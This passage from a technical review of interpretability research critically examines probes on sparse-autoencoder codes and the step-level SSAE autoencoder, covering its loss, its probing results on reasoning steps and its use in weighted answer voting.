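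### Pooled SAE codes against probes on raw activations

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the most thorough test of pooled SAE codes as part of a study of whether SAEs help in practice. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an answer to a science question is right, and whether one sentence entails another. None of the labels apply to steps in a chain of thought.

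Most of their probes used only the last token. They trained k-sparse probes on the SAE codes, with k = 16 or 128, and compared them with five kinds of probe on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each dataset, they chose the best probe on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so that the test results couldn't influence the choice. They did this first with only the raw-activation probes available, and then with the SAE probes added.

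With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers had expected interpretable features to help most when data was scarce or unreliable. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, up to half the labels flipped, and test texts that differed from the training texts. SAE probes gave no advantage on average in any of these conditions.

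These results conflicted with earlier work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, who had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They had pooled over tokens by taking the maximum of each SAE feature and, for their baseline, the maximum of each dimension of the raw activations.

That baseline is weaker than it looks because it can lose features. In the toy dictionary from the pen example, "a person's name" at strength 3 gives the activation (3, 0, 0), and "result of a multiplication" at strength 3 gives (−1.8, 0, −2.4). The maximum of each dimension is (3, 0, 0), which loses the multiplication feature because its direction has no positive entries. The maximum of the two SAE codes keeps both features at 3.

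Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns how to pool the raw activations. It has two learned directions, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q over the tokens

Softmax turns the products into positive weights that sum to 1. The direction v measures the property, and q determines how much each token counts. If q is zero, all tokens count equally and the probe uses their average, which suits the spread feature. If q is large and points along the concentrated feature, nearly all the weight goes to the one token where that feature has strength 3.0. The probe can learn either weighting from the labels.

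They then compared pooled and unpooled probes on a random selection of the datasets, using 128 SAE features:

| SAE probes | Baselines on raw activations | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen by validation | Last token or attention probe, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

Pooling made SAE probes look much better against baselines that used only the last token. But more than half of the wins disappeared when the baselines also used the whole text, so much of the SAE features' apparent advantage came from access to more tokens.

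The paper describes a selection of 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46. The three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46, so the last two rows differ by only five datasets. A win rate also doesn't measure margins. Many of the probes had an AUC above 0.95, so an SAE probe that loses by a few thousandths may still predict the property very well. The experiment is good evidence that pooled SAE codes offer little advantage over raw activations for prediction, but it does not show that the codes lack the information.

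*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, discusses why Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for SAE features in 2025. Pooling alone cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups tried it. But Gallifant and colleagues used the last token for their raw-activation baseline, and the two studies also selected features and trained classifiers differently. The survey calls for a study that varies the pooling, feature selection and probe power while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed.

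*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses a design closer to this. It uses the same four kinds of pooling (mean, maximum, last token and softmax-weighted sum) for linear probes on raw activations and for probes on SAE features, and also includes attention probes. *AbsTopK* (2025) found mean pooling slightly better than maximum pooling for SAE codes on 35 tasks, such as recognising sentiment, topics and programming languages.

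These tasks may favour the mean, because evidence about a text's topic or language tends to recur throughout it. Der and colleagues found that the best pooling depends on the purpose. They gave a language model descriptions of the strongest pooled token-level features of a conversation turn and asked it to pick out that turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with maximum pooling and 87.0% with sum pooling. But when they inspected the lists of features themselves, the maximum was far less reliable at showing a turn's general character, because it favours rare and distinctive words, which help to identify a text but not to describe it.

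Results on reasoning are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that pooled token-level codes predicted step properties better than the last token's code on all seven measures. Wang and colleagues found that pooling could make a token-level feature worse at detecting backtracking, where a text abandons an earlier plan. They first scored each passage by the feature's highest value at any token. When they instead pooled the codes within stretches of 128 tokens and used the highest-scoring stretch, the share of backtracking passages detected fell by 31 percentage points, but the share of decoy passages correctly rejected rose by 24 points. The decoys contained words associated with the token-level features but no backtracking.

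The two results are compatible because the studies compared pooling with different baselines. Yang and colleagues' pooled codes included tokens that the last-token code left out. Wang and colleagues' original score already covered every token, so pooling could only change how much each one counted. If a feature responds strongly to a single word such as "wait", averaging over 128 tokens reduces a strength of 3.0 to about 0.02.

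## An autoencoder that reconstructs whole steps

Researchers can train an autoencoder to give a whole step a single code, instead of pooling the codes of its tokens. Yang and colleagues built such an autoencoder, SSAE, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. SSAE turns a step into a code and then turns the code back into the step's words, whereas a token-level SAE encodes and reconstructs an activation. SSAE can also use the text before the step, both to encode the step and to reconstruct it.

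### How SSAE encodes and rewrites a step

SSAE has two transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with a small sparse layer between them. The first transformer is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Both start from the weights of a small language model. They process step 2 of the pen problem as follows:

1. The encoder receives the context (the question about Ana's pens and step 1), then a separator token, then step 2.
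2. SSAE takes the encoder's final activation at the last position, which is the full stop at the end of step 2. Call this dense vector h.
3. A learned matrix W, a learned offset b and a ReLU turn h into the sparse code: ĥ = ReLU(Wh + b).
4. SSAE takes the embeddings of the context and the separator, which are the vectors a transformer starts from at each token, and appends the code as if it were one more token. If the code is longer than an embedding, SSAE cuts it into segments of the right length and gives each segment its own position.
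5. The decoder continues this sequence one token at a time. Ideally it writes "After giving away 18, she has 60 − 18 = 42."

The third operation is the same as in a plain SAE, but the decoding differs. Each feature in a plain SAE has a fixed direction, whereas a feature's effect on the output in SSAE depends on everything else the decoder receives. For example, the same feature might contribute to "60 − 18" after one context and "32 − 10" after another.

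### The loss and its controller

For a step with tokens t₁ to t_L and context C, training minimises

−(1/L) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | C, ĥ, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) + λ‖ĥ‖₁

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the step's tokens. At each position the decoder receives the true earlier tokens of the step, even if it would have predicted different ones. The second term is the plain SAE's penalty on the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm).

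To avoid tuning λ by hand, Yang and colleagues choose a target for the L1 norm and let a controller adjust λ during training. The controller averages the norm over a window of recent examples, then multiplies λ by 1.01 if the average is above the target or by 0.99 if it is below. It keeps λ between a fixed minimum and maximum. With a target of 10, an average of 12 would raise λ from 0.100 to 0.101. An average of 50 would raise it by the same amount, because the adjustment doesn't depend on how far the average is from the target. λ therefore needs 70 increases in a row to double.

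The controller also relaxes the penalty when codes fall below the target, so training pushes the average norm towards 10 even when a smaller norm would be enough to reconstruct the steps in a dataset.

The penalty alone would not limit how much information a code can hold, because the encoder could divide every strength by 1,000 and the decoder could multiply it by 1,000. This would keep the information and almost eliminate the penalty. Yang and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry of the code, which hides very small strengths.

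### Why the code need not store "60" again

If the decoder had only the code, the code would have to specify every word and number in step 2. But the decoder also has the question and step 1, which already contain most of the material:

| Part of step 2 | What the decoder can use | What the code still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| "After giving away" | The question says that Ana gives pens away | That the step opens this way |
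| "18" | The number is in the question | Very little |
| "she has 60" | Step 1 ends with 60 pens | That the calculation starts from the latest result |
| "− 18" | The number is in the question | That the step subtracts |
| "= 42" | "60 − 18 =" is already written | Nothing, if the decoder can subtract |
| Full stop | A complete calculation | That the step ends here |

Storing "60" again would increase the penalty and hardly improve the reconstruction. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the number is stored with a strength of 0.2, which adds 0.002 to the loss. If the decoder already gives "60" a probability of 0.98 and the stored number raises it to 0.99, the cross-entropy averaged over thirteen tokens falls by only 0.0008. Training would therefore favour leaving the number out. Without the context, the decoder might give "60" a probability of only 0.02. Raising that to 0.99 would reduce the cross-entropy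 by 0.30, far more than the 0.002 penalty.

Errors are harder to leave out of the code. If step 2 ended in "= 32", a decoder that can subtract would predict 42, so the code would have to supply the 32. Since a correct result takes up almost no strength, the extra strength needed for a wrong one could by itself make the code reflect correctness.

### Hundreds of active entries

Yang and colleagues made one version of SSAE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which have about half a billion and one billion parameters respectively. They trained separate SSAEs on three datasets, each cut into steps. GSM8K-Aug has about 385,000 examples that GPT-4 helped generate from GSM8K. NuminaMath-CoT has about 860,000 problems from Chinese school exams and math competitions, and OpenCodeInstruct consists of programming tasks. Miaow-Lab's *Model Card for SSAE Checkpoints*, which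 accompanies the public release, lists five trained SSAEs, three from Qwen and two from Llama.

The expansion factor is 1, so the code has as many entries as h, which is 896 for Qwen. The code takes up a single position in the decoder's input. HuggingAnalist's *sae-qwen2.5-0.5B-res*, a set of token-level SAEs for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, uses 14,336 features, or 16 per dimension. Yang and colleagues say that expanding the vector encourages each entry to match a single concept, but a factor of 1 doesn't expand it. If h contains more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, the code has too few entries for each feature to have its own.

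The sparsity target of 10 applies to the sum of the entries' strengths, not to the number of active entries, so 250 entries of 0.04 meet it just as ten entries of 1.0 do. On GSM8K, an average of 29.01% of the entries were active in the Qwen version (about 260 of 896) and 15.65% in the Llama version (about 320 of 2,048). Even in absolute numbers, both exceed the usual range for a token-level SAE.

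The codes of different steps also overlap a great deal. Yang and colleagues measured their Jaccard similarity, the number of entries active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one, as 0.67 for Qwen and 0.31 for Llama. At a similarity of 0.67, two Qwen codes with 260 active entries each would share about 209 of them, whereas random codes of the same size would share about 75. Many of Qwen's entries must therefore be active in most steps, so knowing that they are active is little help in telling one step from another.

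### How much information fits in a code

Yang and colleagues also estimate how many different codes the decoder could distinguish. Given noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, they require two strengths to differ by four standard deviations, or 0.04. A total strength of 10 then provides at most 250 units of 0.04 to distribute among the 896 entries. As printed, their formula for the number of possible codes is the binomial coefficient "250 choose 896", which is zero because it counts the ways to pick 896 things out of 250.

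The number of codes they describe is instead "(250 + 896) choose 250", because an entry may take several units and some units may remain unused. For example, with at most two units and three entries, there is one code with no units, three with one unit and six with two, for a total of ten, which equals "5 choose 2". For Qwen the formula gives about 2⁸⁶², so a code could hold about 862 bits. Swapping the printed numbers to get "896 choose 250" gives about 760 bits, but this counts only codes in which 250 entries have exactly one unit each.

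Both figures are large for a short sentence. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. Specifying all thirteen tokens of step 2 takes about 224 bits, even without using grammar or context to shorten the encoding. In principle, the code could store step 2 word for word nearly four times.

This limit can't force SSAE to discard redundant information in steps of this length, although Yang and colleagues call it "a rigorous information bottleneck" that does. The penalty still discourages SSAE from storing redundant information, but that is a weaker pressure. The 862 bits are a rough estimate, because 10 is an average that individual codes can exceed, and a trained network is unlikely to use the available space efficiently.

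Because of the noise, the decoder can probably only just distinguish many of the 260 active entries from zero. If their strengths add up to 10, the average is 0.038, slightly less than one distinguishable unit. Some entries are presumably much stronger than average, so many of the others must be even weaker.

### Swapping codes between problems

The encoder receives the whole context, so background information could still enter the code. Yang and colleagues test for this by giving the decoder the code of a step from one problem and the context of another problem.

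For example, in the second problem, Ben might have 4 shelves of 8 books and lend out 10, and the first step might be "4 shelves hold 4 × 8 = 32 books." If the code for Ana's second step contains only what that step added, the decoder might write "After lending out 10, he has 32 − 10 = 22." If the code also contains the background, the decoder might instead write that 5 boxes hold 60 pens.

A language model then compared the decoded text with the context the code came from, scoring it from 1 (a copy or close paraphrase) to 5 (no overlap in meaning). The scores ranged from 4.91 to 4.99, which is good evidence that the decoder rarely restates that context.

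The test does not check whether the decoder reproduces what the original step did. Under its instructions, the judge should give even incoherent text a high score if it doesn't repeat the old context. A decoder that didn't use the code and wrote any plausible next step about Ben's books would also score 5. To test for retained content, the judge would have to assess whether the new step, like the original, subtracts the number of books given away from the latest total.

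Even as a test for leaks, it can miss some. Under its instructions, the judge should count repeated numerical claims as overlap but not penalise numbers that naturally have to appear in both texts, so a stray "18" from Ana's problem might pass. The code might also contain background that the decoder doesn't write out, perhaps because it conflicts with the new context. Training a probe to recover the old "60" from the code would test for this directly.

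### What the features respond to

To find out what individual entries represent, Yang and colleagues use Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that Alex Foote and colleagues introduced in 2023. N2G builds a graph of text patterns for each entry and uses it to predict when the entry will be active. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, recall is the share of actual activations that the graph predicts, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean.

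On GSM8K, the Qwen version with a target of 10 had an F1 score of 79.49%. With a target of 5, the score was 61.03% in the conference paper and 63.81% in the March preprint. With a target of 3, it was 52.73% in the conference paper and 54.29% in the preprint. Yang and colleagues conclude that too small a target forces several concepts into the same entry.

That may be right, but F1 also depends on how often an entry is active. A graph that always predicts activity has an F1 of 45% for an entry active in 29% of steps, but only 18% for one active in 10%. A lower target probably makes entries active less often, so some of the fall could occur even if the entries were equally easy to interpret. The preprint's score on NuminaMath-CoT is also slightly higher at a target of 3 (62.29%) than at 5 (59.74%), which doesn't fit the pattern.

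Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, then gave the patterns short labels, which the researchers grouped into categories. In the Qwen version trained on GSM8K-Aug, the shares were:

- Final resolution, such as stating the answer: 36%
- Calculation and derivation: 26%
- Reasoning, such as steps beginning with "Therefore" or "Because": 20%
- Syntax and structure, including units such as "kg": 18%

In the Llama version, reasoning was the largest category at 40.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the model families. But the two versions also differ in the number of entries and the fraction that are active, and even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn quite different features. Several training runs for each model would show how much the category shares vary by chance.

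A high F1 score means that a person can predict an entry's activity from patterns in the text, which is useful for interpretation. It is weaker evidence that the entry represents a reasoning operation, because an entry whose activity N2G predicts from the word "Therefore" may activate on the word even when no inference follows.

### Changing the code by hand

Yang and colleagues also edited codes and observed how the decoded steps changed. In one case, changing entries shared by different solutions altered the wording and sentence structure. In another, swapping the entries active in only one of two solutions also swapped the solutions' reasoning strategies.

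In the pen problem, one solution might subtract 18 from 60. Another might convert 18 pens to one and a half boxes, leaving three and a half boxes, or 42 pens. Swapping the entries unique to each solution's code should make the decoder write the other strategy in each case.

This is causal evidence about SSAE's decoder, though the paper gives representative cases, not a success rate over many steps. Comparing the edits with random changes of the same size would help show whether the distinction between shared and unique entries matters. Swapping all the unique entries also transfers much of what distinguishes the two codes, so it is unsurprising that the strategy transfers too, and the result does not show that any single entry represents it.

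### Whose features are these?

Training a token-level SAE leaves the language model unchanged, so researchers can run the substitution test on it. SSAE's relation to the original Qwen or Llama model is less direct and depends partly on whether training changed the two transformers.

Yang and colleagues say that the encoder and decoder are "initialized from" the base models and never mention freezing the weights. "Initialized from" normally means that training starts from the copied weights and then changes them. The training instructions published with their code don't mention frozen weights either.

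Miaow-Lab's example code builds SSAE from the named base models, then loads saved weights for the whole model. This would be necessary if training had changed the transformers, but developers sometimes save frozen weights too. It is more likely that the transformers were fine-tuned, but the model card leaves some doubt because it describes each base model as the one "whose activations were encoded", which suggests an unchanged model.

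If training did change the encoder, h is an activation of a modified network that has learned to summarise steps for a particular decoder, not of the original Qwen2.5-0.5B. A feature in the code could then be something the encoder learned for this purpose and the original model never represented. For example, an entry that makes the decoder begin with "After" would be very useful for reconstructing the text, whether or not the original model has a similar feature.

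Even with a frozen encoder, SSAE would not directly show how the model reasons. The encoder reads finished steps, and GPT-4 helped generate the ones in GSM8K-Aug. The activations would show how Qwen processes text it didn't write, which may differ from how it writes its own. The sparse layer also learns to keep whatever helps the decoder reproduce the step's words. It isn't trained to reconstruct h, so a substitution test, which replaces h with its reconstruction, is impossible.

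For the same reason, editing the codes doesn't show that researchers can steer the original model. The edits change what SSAE's decoder writes, and don't involve the original Qwen or Llama. Yang and colleagues also argue that because a probe can predict correctness from the code, a language model must have some awareness of whether a step is correct before writing it. But SSAE produces the code only after the step is finished.

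SSAE's features are therefore best understood as features of a step's text in its context, at least until an experiment connects them to the original model. One useful control would be to train the same architecture from random weights. If its codes contained the same information about steps, that information would not depend on what Qwen or Llama had learned before. In Yang and colleagues' weighted-voting experiments, the SSAE based on Qwen2.5-0.5B already scores solutions written by a different and much larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from their text alone, without the larger model's activations.

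## Predicting a step's length, first token and correctness from its features

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of SSAE with a token-level SAE. They trained probes on each kind of code to predict a step's length, first token, correctness and logicality. SSAE did better on most measures, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and in the slides for their ICML talk they conclude that token-based SAEs "fail to capture" such information. But the widest gaps were on length and first token, which SSAE's training encourages its code to contain. The probes on the token-level SAE also did so badly on these two properties that something may have been wrong with them.

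### The probes, the labels and the baselines

Each probe is a three-layer network that takes one vector per step. Its output depends on the property being predicted: yes or no for correctness and logicality, a token count for length, and a probability for each possible first token. The codes for GSM8K come from SSAEs trained on GSM8K-Aug, and those for MATH-500 come from SSAEs trained on NuminaMath-CoT. Yang and colleagues treat the MATH-500 evaluation as a test on unfamiliar material.

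The labels describe text that SSAE itself generated. To label the code of step 2 in the pen problem, the researchers would turn the code back into text with SSAE's decoder, count the tokens in the decoded step, note the first one, and check whether the step is correct. A program checks correctness on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini judges correctness and logicality on MATH-500.

Two baselines use a token-level SAE. One gives the probe only the code at the step's last token, which for step 2 is the final full stop. The other uses a transformer to pool the codes of the step's tokens into one vector. Each property also has a naive guess that ignores the step. For correctness and logicality, this is the more common label; for length, it is the average; and for the first token, it is the overall frequencies of first tokens in the training data.

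In the table below, "dense" is the encoder's vector h, from which SSAE computes its sparse code. Higher is better for the percentages, and lower is better for length error and perplexity. Length error is the root-mean-square error in tokens, so large errors raise it disproportionately.

| Property and dataset | Naive guess | Token-level SAE, last token | SSAE code, Qwen | SSAE code, Llama | Dense, Qwen | Dense, Llama |
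|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K (%) | 70.49 | 72.44 | 78.58 | 80.55 | 72.30 | 73.42 |
| Correctness, MATH-500 (%) | 70.65 | 86.79 | 82.74 | 86.24 | 74.52 | 79.11 |
| Logicality, MATH-500 (%) | 55.06 | 60.56 | 76.56 | 71.91 | 70.35 | 63.35 |
| Length error, GSM8K | 28.04 | 29.06 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 22.71 | 20.55 |
| Length error, MATH-500 | 33.30 | 31.58 | 1.94 | 1.59 | 30.35 | 29.17 |
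| First-token perplexity, GSM8K | 61.01 | 103.54 | 4.09 | 2.66 | 16.75 | 19.00 |
| First-token perplexity, MATH-500 | 74.96 | 49.17 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 15.91 | 15.95 |

Pooling did better than the last token on every measure, but on GSM8K it didn't help much on the measures where SSAE was strongest. The pooled codes had a length error of 25.79, and their first-token perplexity was 61.55, about the same as the naive guess. But on MATH-500 correctness they scored 86.88%, the best result of any method.

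### What the scores show in SSAE's favour

The naive guess's length error is roughly the standard deviation of step lengths, about 28 tokens on GSM8K. Relative to this baseline, the probe on the Qwen SSAE's code explains about 99.4% of the variance in length, while the probe on the pooled token-level codes explains about 15%. SSAE's code is much better for a researcher who wants one vector per step from which a small network can predict the step's length and first token.

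The pooled baseline also strengthens the case because it addresses the objection that the last token is only one of thirteen in step 2. The results are similar for SSAEs built from two language models, so they aren't specific to Qwen.

The logicality result may be the most interesting, because SSAE's loss has no term for whether a step fits its history. A probe on the Qwen version's code still predicted the judge's verdict 76.56% of the time, 16 points more often than a probe on the last token's code.

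Some of Yang and colleagues' claims are stronger than their results support. They write that SSAE features can "almost perfectly" predict a step's length and first token. That is fair for length, but the first-token perplexity of 4.09 on GSM8K is equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely tokens. They also report an accuracy gain of at least 10% over the naive guess on correctness and logicality. For the Qwen version on GSM8K correctness, the gain is 8.1 percentage points, so the claim holds only in relative terms.

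The preprint's introduction reports an improvement in accuracy "by up to 97.4%" over traditional SAEs, but no accuracy in the table rises by nearly that much. The figure matches the fall in first-token perplexity on GSM8K, from 103.54 for the last token's code to 2.66 for the Llama version of SSAE. The naive guess, which uses no information about the step, already has a perplexity 41% lower than 103.54, so much of the 97.4% comes from comparing SSAE with a probe that did worse than guessing.

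The scores come from a three-layer network, which isn't linear and may combine the code's entries in much more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Yet Yang and colleagues attribute the results to "linear probing" in the abstract on ICML's website, and their slides call the information linearly decodable. A linear probe may well work on the code too, but these scores don't establish that.

### Two of the four answers are part of SSAE's training

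SSAE's encoder reads the finished step and produces a code that must help the decoder reconstruct that step. The decoder relies on the code most at the first token, when the code is its only information about the step.

Suppose the decoder would give "After" a probability of 0.5 from the context alone, and the code can raise this to 0.99. That reduces the average loss over thirteen tokens by 0.053. With λ at 0.01, as in the earlier example, storing the first token would be worthwhile even if it used a strength of 5, half the target for the whole code.

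Length works in a similar way, though less directly. After "42", the decoder could stop or go on with ", so she has 42 pens left." Both endings are sensible, so the code has to include the information needed to choose between them. Without it, the decoder would often predict the wrong next token, and the loss would rise.

Low errors on these two properties therefore mostly confirm that SSAE learned its training task. They also show that a small network can extract this information from the features, which wasn't guaranteed, though it would have been surprising if SSAE had failed.

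The labels make the test even easier. If the decoder always picks its most probable token, the context and the code together determine every token of the decoded step, including the first token and where the step ends. A probe that predicts the step's first token or length from the code is therefore predicting what the decoder will do with that code.

If Yang and colleagues used the same labels for the token-level probes, errors by SSAE's decoder would also have counted against those probes. For example, if the original step 2 begins with "After" but SSAE's decoder writes "She has 60 − 18 = 42", the label would be "She". A probe on the token-level code that correctly predicted "After" would then be marked wrong.

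### Where the token-level probes read

A token-level SAE instead learns to reconstruct the activation at each token. Much of the activation at "After" identifies that word, so the first token should be easy to predict from the code there. But the last-token baseline uses the code at the full stop, twelve tokens later. That code has to represent the punctuation and what may come next, and there's no particular reason for it to keep the sentence's first word.

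SSAE's dense vector also comes from the last position, but its probe did much better, with a perplexity of 16.75 for Qwen. This is probably because training changed the encoder, which learned to bring information about the step's opening to the last position because the decoder receives nothing from any other. A probe on the unmodified Qwen model's activation at the same full stop would show how much of the difference comes from that training.

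The pooled baseline should not have this problem, since the code at "After" is among the codes it combines. Yet its perplexity was no better than the naive guess. The pooling transformer probably never learned to pick out the first code, because the code for "After" should contain useful information about that word.

The same applies to length, which can be determined from the number of codes. Attention takes weighted averages, so the pooling transformer can easily lose this count unless it also receives each token's position, in which case it would only have to find the last one. An error of 25.79 suggests that the pooling lost most of this information, regardless of what the features contain.

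The comparison also favors SSAE because its encoder gets much more training in how to pool a step into one vector. The encoder is a pretrained transformer with half a billion or a billion parameters, and it learns to pool from hundreds of thousands of examples, whereas a pooling network trained only on the probe's labels has much less information to learn from. A closer comparison would keep a token-level SAE fixed, train a transformer to combine its codes into one vector from which a decoder can reconstruct the step, and then run the same probes on that vector.

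### Scores worse than guessing

On GSM8K, the probe on the last token's code did worse than the naive guess on both length (29.06 against 28.04) and the first token (103.54 against 61.01). A lack of useful information in the codes cannot explain this, because a well-trained probe could still roughly match the naive guess by ignoring its input and giving the same answer every time.

Overfitting is a likely cause. The probe may have learned coincidences in the training steps that didn't hold in the test steps. Token-level dictionaries are usually much wider than SSAE's 896 or 2,048 entries, which gives a probe's first layer many more weights with which to fit such coincidences.

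Perplexity makes this kind of failure look worse than it is because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A probe that gives the right first token a probability of 0.9 on half the steps and 0.0001 on the other half has a perplexity of about 105, almost the same as the last-token probe, even though it has found some information. Reporting how often the most probable token was right would distinguish such a probe from a useless one, and so would recalibrating the probabilities on held-out steps.

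Root-mean-square error can also hide how well a probe does on most steps. Suppose 99 of every 100 steps have 15 tokens and the other has 295. Always guessing the average, 17.8, gives an error of about 27.9. A probe that is exactly right on the 99 shorter steps but predicts 15 for the long one has an error of 28.0. Real step lengths will be less extreme, but a standard deviation of 28 tokens is large for grade-school solutions, and a few very long steps may account for much of it. The median error would show how the probes did on a typical step.

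### The dense vector as a check on the probe

The dense vectors in the table must hold at least as much information about each step as the sparse codes do, so comparing the two tests the probe itself. The probe did worse on the dense vectors for every property.

The probe on the dense vector missed roughly 2 bits of information about the first token. On GSM8K, the naive guess's perplexity corresponds to an uncertainty of 5.9 bits, and the perplexity for Qwen's sparse code corresponds to a loss of 2.0 bits. The code must therefore hold about 3.9 bits of information about the first token, and so must the dense vector, but the probe recovered only about 1.9 bits.

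The probe on the dense vector h could have found the rest if its first layer was wide enough. SSAE computes the sparse code from h with a single matrix, an offset and a ReLU, the same operations as one layer of a typical probe. The probe could therefore learn to compute the code in its first layer and use its other layers to read it. It apparently didn't learn this solution in training, perhaps because it had too little data or because the scale of the entries in h made training harder.

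Yang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that disentangling information and removing background makes features more effective. That is true for this kind of probe and this amount of data, and it is a practical reason to prefer the sparse code. But the gap also undermines the argument about token-level SAEs. Here the probe failed to recover information that must have been present, so its failure on the token-level codes can't show that they lack the information.

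Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE codes did no better on average than probes on raw activations when both were carefully tuned. Their probes predicted labels of whole texts rather than step lengths, so this doesn't contradict the SSAE results. But it suggests that better-tuned probes might narrow the gap between SSAE's sparse and dense vectors.

### Correctness and logicality

Token-level codes did best at predicting correctness. On MATH-500, even the last token's code beat both versions of SSAE, and pooling raised the score only from 86.79% to 86.88%. The naive guess is wrong on 29.35% of the steps, and the pooled codes cut that error rate by more than half. The lead over the Llama version of SSAE is only 0.64 points and may be due to chance. Even so, these scores show that token-level codes hold usable information about correctness. Yang and colleagues state that the codes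 perform about as well as the naive baselines on most properties, but correctness is an exception.

On GSM8K the order is reversed. The last token's code is only 2 points above the naive guess, while the two SSAE codes are 8 and 10 points above it. The datasets differ in several ways, including the source of the labels. The GSM8K labels come from a program that checks numbers, which will pass a badly explained step if the arithmetic works. The other labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which might be influenced by the wording, and a token-level SAE has plenty of features for wording. Labeling the GSM8K steps with GPT-4o-mini as well would show whether the source of the labels explains the reversal.

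Taking the correctness labels from decoded text may also favor SSAE's code. If the original step was right but SSAE's decoder changed "= 42" to "= 32", the code would be labeled "incorrect". The probe would then partly learn which codes the decoder garbles. SSAE's code determines what the decoder writes, so it would have an advantage over the token-level code, which comes from the original step. Basing the labels on the original steps would remove the problem.

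SSAE's code may also reflect correctness simply because storing a wrong result takes stronger activations than storing a right one. In that case, the probe may be detecting that the step is surprising. The probability that the original language model gives to each number in the step could provide much the same signal without an autoencoder, and would also be a useful baseline for the token-level codes.

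Length is another possible shortcut, if longer steps are more often wrong. SSAE's code contains the length almost exactly, so its probe could use it. A probe trained on length alone would be worth trying on GSM8K, where SSAE leads by 6 to 8 points. Length can't be the main reason for the token-level result on MATH-500, because the last token's code predicted length there only slightly better than the average did.

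For logicality, the advantage over the last token's code is harder to dismiss. Much of it seems to come from the encoder, because the Qwen version's dense vector already scored 70.35%, against 60.56% for the last token's code. It makes sense that the encoder would represent how a step relates to its context, since the decoder receives the context and needs information about how to use it. However, the labels come from a single language model, and human annotators often disagree about logicality.

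### What other researchers can check

Yang and colleagues don't identify the token-level SAE they used. This matters for the comparison because SAEs for the same model differ in layer, dictionary size, number of active features and training text. SSAE was trained on mathematical steps. If the token-level SAE came from a public collection trained on general web text, some of the difference in results would come from the training data rather than from using steps instead of tokens.

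The SSAE results are easier to check. Yang and colleagues have published code that generates the probe data, trains and evaluates the classifiers, and runs the voting experiments described below. Miaow-Lab's release includes the weights for both GSM8K versions and for the Qwen version trained on NuminaMath-CoT, but not a Llama version trained on NuminaMath-CoT or any token-level SAE. Reproducing the Llama results on MATH-500 therefore requires training that Llama version first.

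No independent replication seems to have appeared. Wang and colleagues cite SSAE in their paper on SAEs for passages, and comment that a broader input doesn't by itself determine which features an SAE learns. They didn't repeat the step-level test, but their design avoids one of its weaknesses, which is that SSAE differs from a token-level SAE in its input, prediction target, width, sparsity and training data all at once. Their SAEs all use the same layer of the same model, with the same dictionary size, number of active features and amount of text, so they can vary the input and the prediction target separately.

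### Voting with the correctness probe

Yang and colleagues also put the correctness probe to use. A common way to improve a model's answers is to sample several solutions to a problem and take the most frequent final answer, a method called self-consistency. They give each sampled solution a weight that depends on how likely the probe thinks it is to be correct. The score of an answer a is

Score(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ^τ, summed over the samples whose answer is a

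where pᵢ is the probe's probability for sample i and τ controls how much the probe matters. With τ = 0, every sample has a weight of 1 and the method is an ordinary majority vote.

Suppose a model attempts the pen problem five times. Two solutions give 42, and the probe assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Three solutions give 32, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The majority vote picks 32. With τ = 1, the score is 1.7 for 42 and 1.4 for 32, so the weighted vote picks 42, the right answer.

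The experiments used 16 samples per problem. In the first set, the probes scored solutions from the small models on which SSAE is based. SVAMP and MultiArith are collections of arithmetic word problems, like GSM8K but easier. In the second set, the probe based on Qwen2.5-0.5B scored solutions by two larger models, on MATH-500 and on problems from AIME, a hard American high-school competition. The last column gives the number of extra problems solved, assuming 500 GSM8K, 300 SVAMP, 180 MultiArith and 30 AIME problems, which fit the published percentages.

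| Model and test | Average single solution (%) | Majority vote (%) | Weighted vote (%) | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 30.40 | 46.20 | 46.80 | 3 of 500 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SVAMP | 19.33 | 29.67 | 33.00 | 10 of 300 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MultiArith | 35.56 | 59.44 | 61.67 | 4 of 180 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 12.00 | 16.60 | 19.40 | 14 of 500 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SVAMP | 32.33 | 48.00 | 50.33 | 7 of 300 |
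| Llama-3.2-1B, MultiArith | 67.22 | 82.78 | 83.89 | 2 of 180 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 74.00 | 80.20 | 80.80 | 3 of 500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 12.08 | 16.67 | 16.67 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 6.46 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, MATH-500 | 94.30 | 95.60 | 95.60 | 0 of 500 |
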